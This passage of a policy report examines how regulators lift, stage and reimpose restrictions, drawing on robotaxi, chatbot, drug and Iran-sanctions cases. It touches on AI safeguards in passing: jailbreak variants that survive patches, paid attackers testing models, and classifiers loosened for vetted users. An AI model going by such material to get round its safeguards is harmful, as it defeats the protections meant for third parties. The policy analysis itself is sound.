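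A regulator that restores a service before finishing its investigation risks losing its case later. The Italian public still got the privacy notice and the objection form, because OpenAI had introduced both before the service returned. But the annulment suggests that a regulator should be wary of leaving its most important demands until later, when its only leverage left is a penalty that a court may cancel.

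### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took longer over DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. The company admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law. On the commission's recommendation, it suspended new downloads on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open, so the restriction stopped the problem from growing while the commission investigated.

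The commission found that DeepSeek had transferred personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The app had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. DeepSeek said it had used the service to improve security and the user experience.

By the time the commission published its findings in late April, DeepSeek had stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine, given users a way to keep their prompts out of training, and added an age check. The commission told it to delete the prompts already transferred, establish a legal basis for its overseas transfers, and publish a full privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed under a revised privacy policy on 28 April, after a 72-day suspension. DeepSeek then had to report how it had carried out the remaining recommendations.

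For some of these changes, inspecting and measuring are nearly the same thing. An engineer can record the data leaving a phone and see whether prompts go to a company's servers. The result does not depend on whether a user finds the right words, as it did with Grok, so one careful inspection is fairly strong evidence until the next software update. The commission could see that the data had stopped flowing, but an outsider can hardly prove that a company in Beijing has deleted every copy.

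### Cruise and the missing video

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

The next day, Cruise met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV said Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that the company's staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, that nobody had pointed it out, and that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing the whole video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus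 them" attitude to regulators.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could fix the safety problem with software, and within weeks it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The misrepresentation was much harder to fix, because the DMV depends on companies for most of what it knows about their crashes. Earlier that year Cruise had published figures showing fewer collisions per mile than human drivers had, but a regulator that suspects a company of leaving things out has to question its favourable statistics too.

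The DMV set no end date. It said it had told Cruise what steps to take and would not reinstate the permits until Cruise had met the requirements to the DMV's satisfaction. Cruise replaced its leadership and slowly resumed driving with people behind the wheel. It also paid several penalties, including a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 for a false report to federal investigators. The following month General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, so it is not known what evidence the DMV would have accepted.

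### Waymo's two returns to the freeway

Waymo began offering the public driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove into closed construction lanes in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven of them did so in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo's own safety committee then stopped freeway driving.

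In June Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Recalling a robotaxi usually means updating its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributed the fault to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo returned to the freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Holt's *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (2026).

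The July return relied on Waymo's own statement that it had updated the software. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* reports that the company called its pause voluntary, and a company that pauses voluntarily can usually resume without anyone's approval. This holds during a US recall too, because manufacturers choose and install their own remedies without the federal agency approving them first.

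On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended public freeway rides in its other markets. It still provides more than half a million trips a week on city streets.

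The ban will last until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Because the actions must be "effective", Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, not just install an update. This is the right kind of evidence, but the DMV has not announced how many closures a car must handle correctly or who will run the tests.

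Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns officers directing traffic at intersections, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo was still working to fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), compared with 3,871 in June. In early December the ban remained in force, with no date for a decision.

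The June update may have fixed the faults it targeted but left others that had the same result, much as a patch for one jailbreak can leave its variants working. Something similar may have happened with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let cars drive off while a bus still had its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) recorded that every affected car had received the new version, so an inspector checking installations that December would have found nothing wrong. But cars went on passing stopped buses, and most of the violations now on record happened after the date Waymo gave for the fix. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed.

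### What miles and crash rates can show

A crash rate measures how the whole system performs on real roads, including the effects of faults that nobody anticipated. A company's promise shows only what it intends, and inspectors can miss problems they didn't think to look for. Regulators can also compare the crash rate with that of the human drivers the cars replace.

By that measure Waymo does well. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The study found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, although differences in the roads and conditions compared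 could explain part of it.

Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The company puts this reduction at 82 per cent, which implies that its cars had about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026.

Rarer harms take far more driving to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. This is the rule of three again, applied to miles instead of tests, since three divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million, the American death rate they used.

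None of this addresses the DMV's concern about construction zones. The 16 cars that entered closures in April, May and November hit nobody, so they added nothing to the crash rate. Suppose each entry had a 2 per cent chance of killing or badly injuring a worker, which is far more than anyone would accept on a building site. The chance of 16 entries without such an accident would still be 0.98¹⁶, or 72 per cent, so the clean record does not show that the danger is small.

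The average also mixes different roads and different victims. A car can be much safer than a human driver at thousands of ordinary junctions and much worse at one uncommon task. Passengers get most of the benefit from safer driving at junctions, while road workers, who did not choose to share their workplace with the software, face the risk at lane closures. Because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, a fault can recur within minutes. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, a mistake that seven human drivers would be less likely to make together unless the signs were at fault.

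The ban may itself cause injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often, and those injuries belong in C, the harm done by keeping the restriction. But the 82 per cent figure covers all roads, so it does not show how much safer Waymo is on freeways. The DMV also limited the harm by letting the cars stay on city streets.

To judge a specific failure, the regulator needs to know how often it happens per closure encountered. In May Waymo said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Many of those zones were presumably on city streets, where cars move slowly and the cones look different, so the figure doesn't show how many freeway closures the cars handled. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 freeway closures without an error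 to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Those closures would have to be largely separate, because a hundred cars driving past the same cones on the same night would count as little more than one test.

Waymo could collect some of this evidence without putting road workers at risk, by staging closures on a test track and counting how often a safety driver has to intervene on freeways outside California. The DMV could choose some of the track layouts and keep them secret until the test. Similarly, chatbot regulators could run a fixed set of forbidden requests before and after the fix, which would cost far less than staging 3,000 road closures.

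### The cases compared

No authority in these cases is known to have measured, before restoring access, how often the harm still happened. California is the first to demand something close to that measurement, after a return based on the company's word failed.

| Case | Trigger | Length of restriction | Evidence accepted | Who verified | Terms after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Indonesia | Sexualised images of real people | 22 days | Written promise | Nobody before the return; the ministry was to test afterwards | Supervision; ministry can block again |
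| Grok, Malaysia | Same | About two weeks | "Confirmation" of new measures | Regulator did not say | Monitoring; action if X breaks the law |
| Grok, Philippines | Same | About five days | Inspected change, no published results | Government cybercrime centre | Monitoring |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, training on personal data, no age check | About four weeks | Inspected changes, with promises on age verification | Data protection authority | Later deadlines; fine in 2024, annulled in 2026 |
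| DeepSeek, South Korea | Transfers of user data without consent | 72 days, new downloads only | Inspected changes | Data protection commission | Delete transferred prompts; report on compliance |
| Cruise, California | Pedestrian dragged; crash information withheld | Never lifted | None | DMV would have decided | No driverless return |
| Waymo, California freeways | Cars entering construction closures; police traffic break | In force since 11 November 2026 | None yet; the DMV wants proof that the fix is effective | DMV will decide | Not yet set |

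## Restoring access in stages

A regulator can lift a restriction in stages, allowing the safer uses of a product first and deciding about the rest later. The FDA does this when it changes a full clinical hold to a partial one. California made a similar division when it imposed a restriction in November 2026, barring Waymo's cars from freeways but still allowing them on city streets. Lifting a restriction in stages limits the damage if the safeguard fails, and it can produce evidence that no earlier test could.

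| Stage by | What it limits | What the regulator can learn | What would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Who can suffer or cause harm | What happened to each known user | Enough users, followed for long enough, who resemble the next group |
| Use | The most dangerous tasks | Whether the line between allowed and forbidden uses holds | A test of the next use's own hazards |
| Place | The conditions the product meets | How it performs in those conditions | Evidence from the new conditions, such as staged road closures |
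| Volume | The number of failures before anyone notices | How often common faults occur | A low fault rate, and enough inspectors for a higher volume |
| Time | How long a mistake can last | Whether harm grows with exposure | Good results by a date fixed in advance |

Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. Abbott could make special formula without making Similac, but an AI developer has to infer a user's purpose from a prompt. Limits by place work for cars but much less well for software, because someone can use an AI model in one country to attack a network in another. A cap on volume, like the FAA's limit on Boeing's monthly output of 737s, does not require the regulator to judge users or purposes, but it restricts harmless and dangerous activity alike. A time limit ends access unless the regulator acts, so the temporary licences that kept Rusal's subsidiaries open would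 have lapsed if OFAC had not renewed them.

### Tysabri comes back with a register

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the coating of nerve fibres. The drug keeps immune cells out of the brain. This helps control the disease but may also weaken the brain's defences against the JC virus, which at least half of adults carry without symptoms. In a few patients the virus causes progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables them.

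The FDA approved Tysabri in November 2004. In February 2005 its manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew the drug after three trial patients developed PML, and the FDA put the trials on hold. Two of the three were among 1,869 patients with MS, and the third was among 1,043 with Crohn's disease. Alice Hughes (2011), a safety official at the FDA, recalled in *Changes in the Incidence of PML in Tysabri-treated Patients* that the agency roughly estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000. With only three cases, the true figure could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 3 in 1,000. Nobody knew the risk of taking Tysabri for many years, or of taking it alone, since all three patients had also taken other drugs that act on the immune system.

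A re-examination of the trial patients found no more cases, and the FDA let a trial resume in February 2006. The agency's staff still thought it "unclear for which patients" the benefits would outweigh the danger, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval*. In March all 12 members of an advisory panel voted to bring the drug back, but five opposed offering it as a first treatment.

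Tysabri returned on 5 June 2006. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* sets out the terms, which limited who could take the drug and how. It was for MS patients whom other treatments had failed or made ill, and it was to be taken on its own. Under a programme called TOUCH, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Each patient had a brain scan before starting, so that doctors could later tell PML from a worsening of MS. Doctors checked patients at three months, at six months and every six months after that, and reported to Biogen. FDAnews (2006) reported that an FDA official acknowledged that more patients would die.

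### From one estimate to many

To calculate the risk of PML, the FDA needed the number of cases and the number of people who had taken Tysabri for a given time. Side-effect reports usually provide only an incomplete count of cases. TOUCH provided both numbers, which Hughes called a "unique position".

By 2009, about 52,000 people had received Tysabri since its approval, more than ten times as many as in the trials, and six of them had developed PML while taking it alone, according to Practical Neurology. Keeping patients off other immune drugs had not removed the danger. The FDA then found that the risk rose with the length of treatment and was higher in people who had previously taken drugs that weaken the immune system.

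A blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, which show past infection, separated patients by risk much more sharply. The table combines Hughes's figures with those in the FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) and *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2012).

| Estimate from | Patients | PML cases per 1,000 |
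|---|---|---|
| 2006 | All | About 1 |
| Early 2011 | Up to 24 infusions, usually one every four weeks | 0.3 |
| Early 2011 | 25 to 36 infusions | 1.5 |
| Early 2011 | 37 to 48 infusions | 0.9 |
| 2012 | No antibodies | 0.09 or fewer |
| 2012 | Antibodies, up to 2 years' treatment, no earlier immunosuppressant | Under 1 |
| 2012 | Antibodies, up to 2 years' treatment, earlier immunosuppressant | 2 |
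| 2012 | Antibodies, 2 to 4 years' treatment, no earlier immunosuppressant | 4 |
| 2012 | Antibodies, 2 to 4 years' treatment, earlier immunosuppressant | 11 |

To produce the 2012 figures, researchers needed both the register and blood taken before the illness. They had such blood samples for 54 patients who later developed PML, and all 54 had antibodies. The FDA assumed that 55 per cent of all MS patients on the drug had them. The overall rate by then was 2.1 per 1,000, so if every case fell within that 55 per cent, the rate among them was 2.1 divided by 0.55, or about 3.8 per 1,000. Splitting this group by length of treatment and earlier drugs gave the separate estimates.

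The average risk was therefore about twice the 2006 estimate, but the drug had become easier to use sensibly. A patient without antibodies could take it at a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 or less. Someone with all three risk factors faced a risk of about 1 in 90 and could discuss other treatments with a doctor. Later European estimates also account for antibody levels. For patients in their sixth year of treatment who had not taken immunosuppressants, the risk ranges from 0.6 per 1,000 at low antibody levels to 10 per 1,000 at high levels, according to HALMED's *PML risk estimates per 1,000 patients in anti-JC virus antibody positive patients*.

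Doctors should repeat the antibody test about every six months, because a patient's status can change during treatment. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) describes a study in which 10.9 per cent of patients who began without antibodies acquired them while on the drug. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the programme for never requiring doctors to report the test result. The criticism is fair, because the register was meant to find out who was in danger.

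TOUCH data also pointed to longer gaps between infusions as a safeguard, which nobody had proposed in 2006. *Reduced Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) with Natalizumab Extended Interval Dosing* (Zhovtis Ryerson, Foley and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with antibodies who had longer gaps with those on the usual four-week schedule. The risk of PML was 81 to 97 per cent lower with the longer gaps, depending on how the researchers defined them. The study was not randomised, and some of the researchers worked for Biogen, but bias is unlikely to explain all of so large a difference.

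It is less clear whether better sorting reduced the number of people who fell ill. Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) reports that the cumulative American rate rose until 2015 and then stayed at about 2.1 to 2.2 per 1,000 until 2023. The researchers, from Biogen and a statistics company, thought doctors were using the newer risk estimates. A cumulative rate changes slowly because it includes all past cases, so a flat rate could hide a fall in new ones. But *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* found only a modest fall in the nearly four years after antibody testing began.

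### Trusted access to AI models

An MS patient who accepts the risk of PML bears it herself. When someone misuses an AI model, the victims are mostly other people, and there is no equivalent of the blood test for PML risk to identify users who mean harm. Trusted access programs still try to sort users by checking who they are and what they want the model for.

As of late 2026, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for work such as analysing malware and checking software patches, and individuals and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red allows authorised simulated attacks and vulnerability research, and with few exceptions only organisations can get it. OpenAI vets applicants itself. It may ask for evidence of identity and details of their security expertise and intended work, and it also considers whether they would strengthen cybersecurity more widely.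 It has published these factors but not the standard an applicant must meet to be approved.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must show a government identity document and log in with a physical security key. The key guards against a thief taking over a trusted account, which the identity check could not prevent. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

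Approval loosens the safeguards without removing them, to a degree that depends on the model. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red users. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval. A new model can therefore start with the most closely vetted users and move to a wider group later. That makes sense if rival tools catch up in the meantime, but OpenAI has not announced what evidence it would need to move a model from one tier to the next.

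In September 2026, Anthropic announced one model with two sets of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted people who work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government. At launch, Mythos 5.1 went only to a set of American organisations, much as Mythos 5 had gone to named ones in June.

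These checks establish identity and a plausible purpose, but not what an employee of an approved company will do next year, so a developer still has to watch how trusted users behave.

### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It initially offered the models to only about 20 organisations, at the government's request. Although this was a new release, officials had to decide whom to let in first and what to require before letting in everyone else, just as they would when restoring access.

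The customers needed government clearance. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not identify the customers or say what kinds of organisations they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the government's criteria were unclear and that officials hoped the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments got the models.

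OpenAI accepted this limit as the quickest route to a general release, but objected to it publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected a staggered release but not a rule that officials must approve each customer.

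OpenAI wanted the preview to test whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they let legitimate users work normally. Approved companies could tell it a good deal about needless refusals but very little about misuse, since officials had picked them because they were unlikely to attempt any. Evidence on misuse had to come from further tests by CAISI and from people paid to attack the models, who had two more weeks of work planned.

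On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the models. A White House official denied it, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided when to release. The models went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Neither side had announced in advance what result would end or prolong the first stage, and neither published what the 20 customers had experienced, so the public learned nothing from their use of the models. The delay did give OpenAI time to repair weaknesses that testers reported.

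### Anthropic loosens its biology safeguard

A company can also stage access without being ordered to. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it divided access by use, blocking almost all biology requests because its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities not available elsewhere. Building a classifier precise enough to block only the dangerous requests would have taken weeks or months longer, and delaying the launch until then would have kept programmers waiting over a problem unrelated to their work.

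To narrow the block, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result.

The published evidence is mostly about the benefit, an 85 per cent fall in diverted biology requests. A classifier that had merely become more lenient could also have produced that fall. The company addressed the danger by reporting that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons. It did not give the rate of missed requests before and after the change, and it described no outside test of the new version.

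The change was still probably modest. It mainly unblocked requests that fell within Anthropic's safety margin, and professional research stayed blocked. Opening that research to vetted scientists through Mythos 5.1 is a much larger step. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although the company had let outsiders examine a near-final version for other dangers.

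### When a quiet first stage misleads

Suppose a product harms 1 user in 10,000, and the first stage admits 1,000 users. The chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the regulator took the absence of cases as proof of safety and opened the product to 10 million people, it should expect about 1,000 of them to be harmed. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, the first stage would need about 30,000 users.

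Small stages are still useful. In this example, the first stage would hurt 0.1 people on average and quickly expose any fault that affects 1 user in 50. The regulator can also count warning signs that are more common than the harm itself, such as bypasses that users report before anyone has exploited them. It can keep counting after the product is widely available, as TOUCH did.

Delayed harms are harder to detect, because even a large group can look safe for years. In 2009 the cumulative rate of PML in TOUCH was 0.27 per 1,000, about a quarter of the 2006 estimate. An official deciding then whether to drop the programme would have had reassuring data from more than 37,000 patients. By 2015 the rate was 2.25 per 1,000, more than eight times as high, because many more patients had by then taken the drug for over two years. A stage therefore has to last at least as long as the harm takes to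 appear, or the regulator has to keep following the early users after it admits others.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Tysabri's trials could not show the risk of taking the drug on its own for several years, as most later patients did. With AI, the difference is deliberate because vetting is meant to keep attackers out. A regulator can partly correct for this by hiring skilled attackers during the first stage and admitting some ordinary users early, with limits on volume. However, hired attackers are few, and neither group will behave exactly like the public. A year without incidents among trusted users is therefore weak evidence that general release would not lead to misuse, and tests of the safeguards should count for more.

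Stages that work can become permanent. Twenty years after Tysabri (natalizumab) returned to the market, the FDA still requires a restricted programme for the drug. In July 2026 it approved a change to the programme for Tyruko, Sandoz's near-copy. FDA's *Supplement Approval* requires a yearly assessment and an adequate rationale from Sandoz for removing any part of the programme. This seems right for a drug that still causes PML. It would be harder to defend if the danger had gone and the programme continued because nobody had the job of ending it. A fixed review date helps prevent this, especially if the regulator must then give reasons for continuing. Restrictions on AI models need frequent review, because a capability that only one company offers in June may be freely downloadable by the following spring.

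Finally, selection tends to favour large or well-connected organisations. Daybreak Red is closed to most individuals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* takes only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear the government could choose at will which companies reach the market if there are no published criteria. An independent researcher who finds flaws in widely used software may have as good a use for the model as a bank does, but be much less likely to get access.

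The defence of admitting large organisations first is that they are easier to verify and often run the systems that most need protecting. A hospital network has a security team, a legal department and something to lose if it misuses its access. That justifies letting such organisations in first, but not keeping everyone else out once the vetting works. OpenAI's lower tier already accepts individuals, and under its rules buying a product does not guarantee access. A regulator could go further by publishing the criteria and letting universities or professional bodies vouch for people without a large employer. It could also reserve some early places for small applicants, which would make the first users a little more like later ones.

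## Putting a restriction back

Staged access limits the damage from a bad decision only if the regulator can go back a stage. A workable rule for putting a restriction back needs a trigger (the event that starts the process), someone to watch for it, someone with the power to act, a time limit, and a way for the restricted party to contest the result. A gap in any of these can make the rest useless. For example, a drug trial's promise to stop dosing after a serious liver injury doesn't protect patients if doctors don't test their livers.

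Reimposition is automatic if the trigger alone brings the restriction back, and discretionary if an official must decide to reimpose it. It is presumptive if the restriction returns after a set period unless somebody decides otherwise. Most of the powers in the earlier cases are discretionary. For example, OFAC can relist Rusal, Indonesia can block Grok again, and the commerce secretary can require a new licence for Anthropic's models.

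Discretion helps when something happens that nobody foresaw, but it lets officials do nothing. The official who lifted a restriction may have to admit a mistake to put it back, while the company and its customers argue against it. An automatic rule avoids this problem, but a false alarm triggers it as easily as a real one. A presumptive rule leaves time to catch a false alarm, and the restriction still returns if nobody acts. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a presumptive rule, and three governments have since used it.

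### The 30-day rule for Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for an end to UN sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

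Before the UN sanctions could end, Iran had to complete a numbered list of actions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had to verify them. The American ambassador told the Council that the agreement would cut Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two-thirds and eliminate 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. The IAEA's *January 2016 Board Report* (2016) confirmed on 16 January that Iran had taken every action on the list. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote in *IAEA Director General’s Statement on Iran* that inspectors had checked this on the ground. The sanctions ended without another vote when the Council received the report.

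To bring the sanctions back, any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

This reversed the usual effect of the veto. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a Council resolution, so Russia could ordinarily block a proposal to punish Iran. Under Resolution 2231, the proposal was to continue Iran's sanctions relief, so a veto would restore the sanctions. Iran's supporters could insist on a vote, because the Council's president had to propose the resolution if nobody else did within ten days. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting that Iran had resolved the problem.

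The resolution gave some protection to companies that had done business with Iran in good faith, because the returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier. But work under those contracts had to comply with the old sanctions as well as the agreement, so the resolution did more to protect companies from punishment for past trade than to let them continue it.

A government could use the power to restore sanctions based on its own belief, without a finding by inspectors, which made the power quick to use and easy to dispute. Using it could also destroy the agreement, because Iran had said it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The power expired on 18 October 2025.

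### Europe uses the power

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the nuclear limits. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions as well. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution gave it a fixed right to do so, even though it had left the agreement. Most of the Council dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. The drafters had named the states that could restore the sanctions but had not settled whether a state would keep that power after leaving.

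Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, waited another four and a half years to act. Their delay is understandable because they could use the threat only once and were still trying to revive the agreement. In July 2025, according to the German Federal Foreign Office, they offered to extend the October deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, complied with its inspection obligations and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium.

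The E3 (2025) notified the Council on 28 August, citing "clear factual evidence". According to *Iran* (2025) by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, the E3's letter put Iran's enriched uranium at more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the limit. Iran had enriched some of it to 60 per cent purity. The agreement allowed 3.67 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent.

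The expiry date forced the E3 to decide at a bad moment. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections, but nobody could have verified its results before the 30 days ran out. If the E3 had waited to see whether it worked, they might have lost the power permanently.

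On 19 September four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and nine voted against. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

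Iran objected that the E3 had broken their own commitments and so had no standing to enforce the agreement. Russia added that the participants had never agreed to activate the agreement's dispute procedure, and China argued that restoring sanctions would damage diplomacy. After 18 October, Iran, Russia and China maintained that Resolution 2231 had expired, along with every sanction it covered. The E3 replied that they had activated the dispute procedure in January 2020 and followed the resolution "to the letter". The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) summarises the exchange.

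The E3 have the stronger argument about procedure, because the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the agreement's procedures before notifying the Council. It is less clear whether a state that has not met its own commitments may still use the power, since the resolution does not address this. No court or panel had authority to rule on either point, so each side acted on its own reading.

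### What happened to the restored sanctions

The European Union restored its measures against Iran on 29 September, according to CDE Almería, a documentation centre. The UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* lists 121 renewed designations of people and organisations. Canada also imposed sanctions, according to The New Region's *US, UK, Canada impose new snapback sanctions on Iran* (2025). On 1 October Turkey, Iran's neighbour and trading partner, ordered a freeze on the assets of Iran's atomic energy organisation and others. Sinaiee's *Erdogan's Iran sanctions order fuels anger and debate over Ankara motives* (2025) reports that the organisation denied Turkey had frozen its assets.

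UN sanctions bind every member state, but each state must apply them through its own laws, and Russia made clear it would not, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that opposition from two permanent Security Council members can make the sanctions partly ineffective in practice.

The Security Council committee that oversees the sanctions held no meetings in the nine months to June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It allowed 13 exemptions from the asset freeze, but China and Russia apparently blocked an update to the sanctions list and the appointment of eight experts to investigate violations. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the expert panel's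 mandate, so the panel ended without ever having had a member. The sanctions remain in force. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that Western governments may set up their own monitoring team, as they did after a Russian veto ended a similar panel on North Korea in 2024.

Resolution 2231 protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring. The committee appoints experts by consensus, and extending their mandate takes an ordinary resolution, which can be vetoed. The sanctions therefore returned with full legal force, but nobody had the official job of reporting violations. For example, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the United States accuses Russia of breaching a restored resolution by sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, a claim that an expert panel could have examined.

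The sanctions might have had only a modest effect even with full monitoring. *Snapback*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that American sanctions had already frightened off most businesses. The Council on Foreign Relations found that China buys about 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports and that it was unclear who would inspect cargo. This helps to explain why the threat failed to keep Iran within the limits, since a threat to take away a benefit works poorly on a party that has already lost most of it.

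Reimposing UN sanctions may also have reduced the IAEA's access to information. Iran responded that it would suspend its new agreement with the inspectors, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A regulator that depends on the restricted party for access should secure that access separately, so that it can still monitor the danger when it reimposes a restriction.

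### What a regulator cannot take back

The restored sanctions did not remove the uranium Iran had enriched or erase what its engineers had learned from running advanced centrifuges. Lifting a restriction on an AI model can have similarly lasting effects, and the number of them depends largely on where the model runs.

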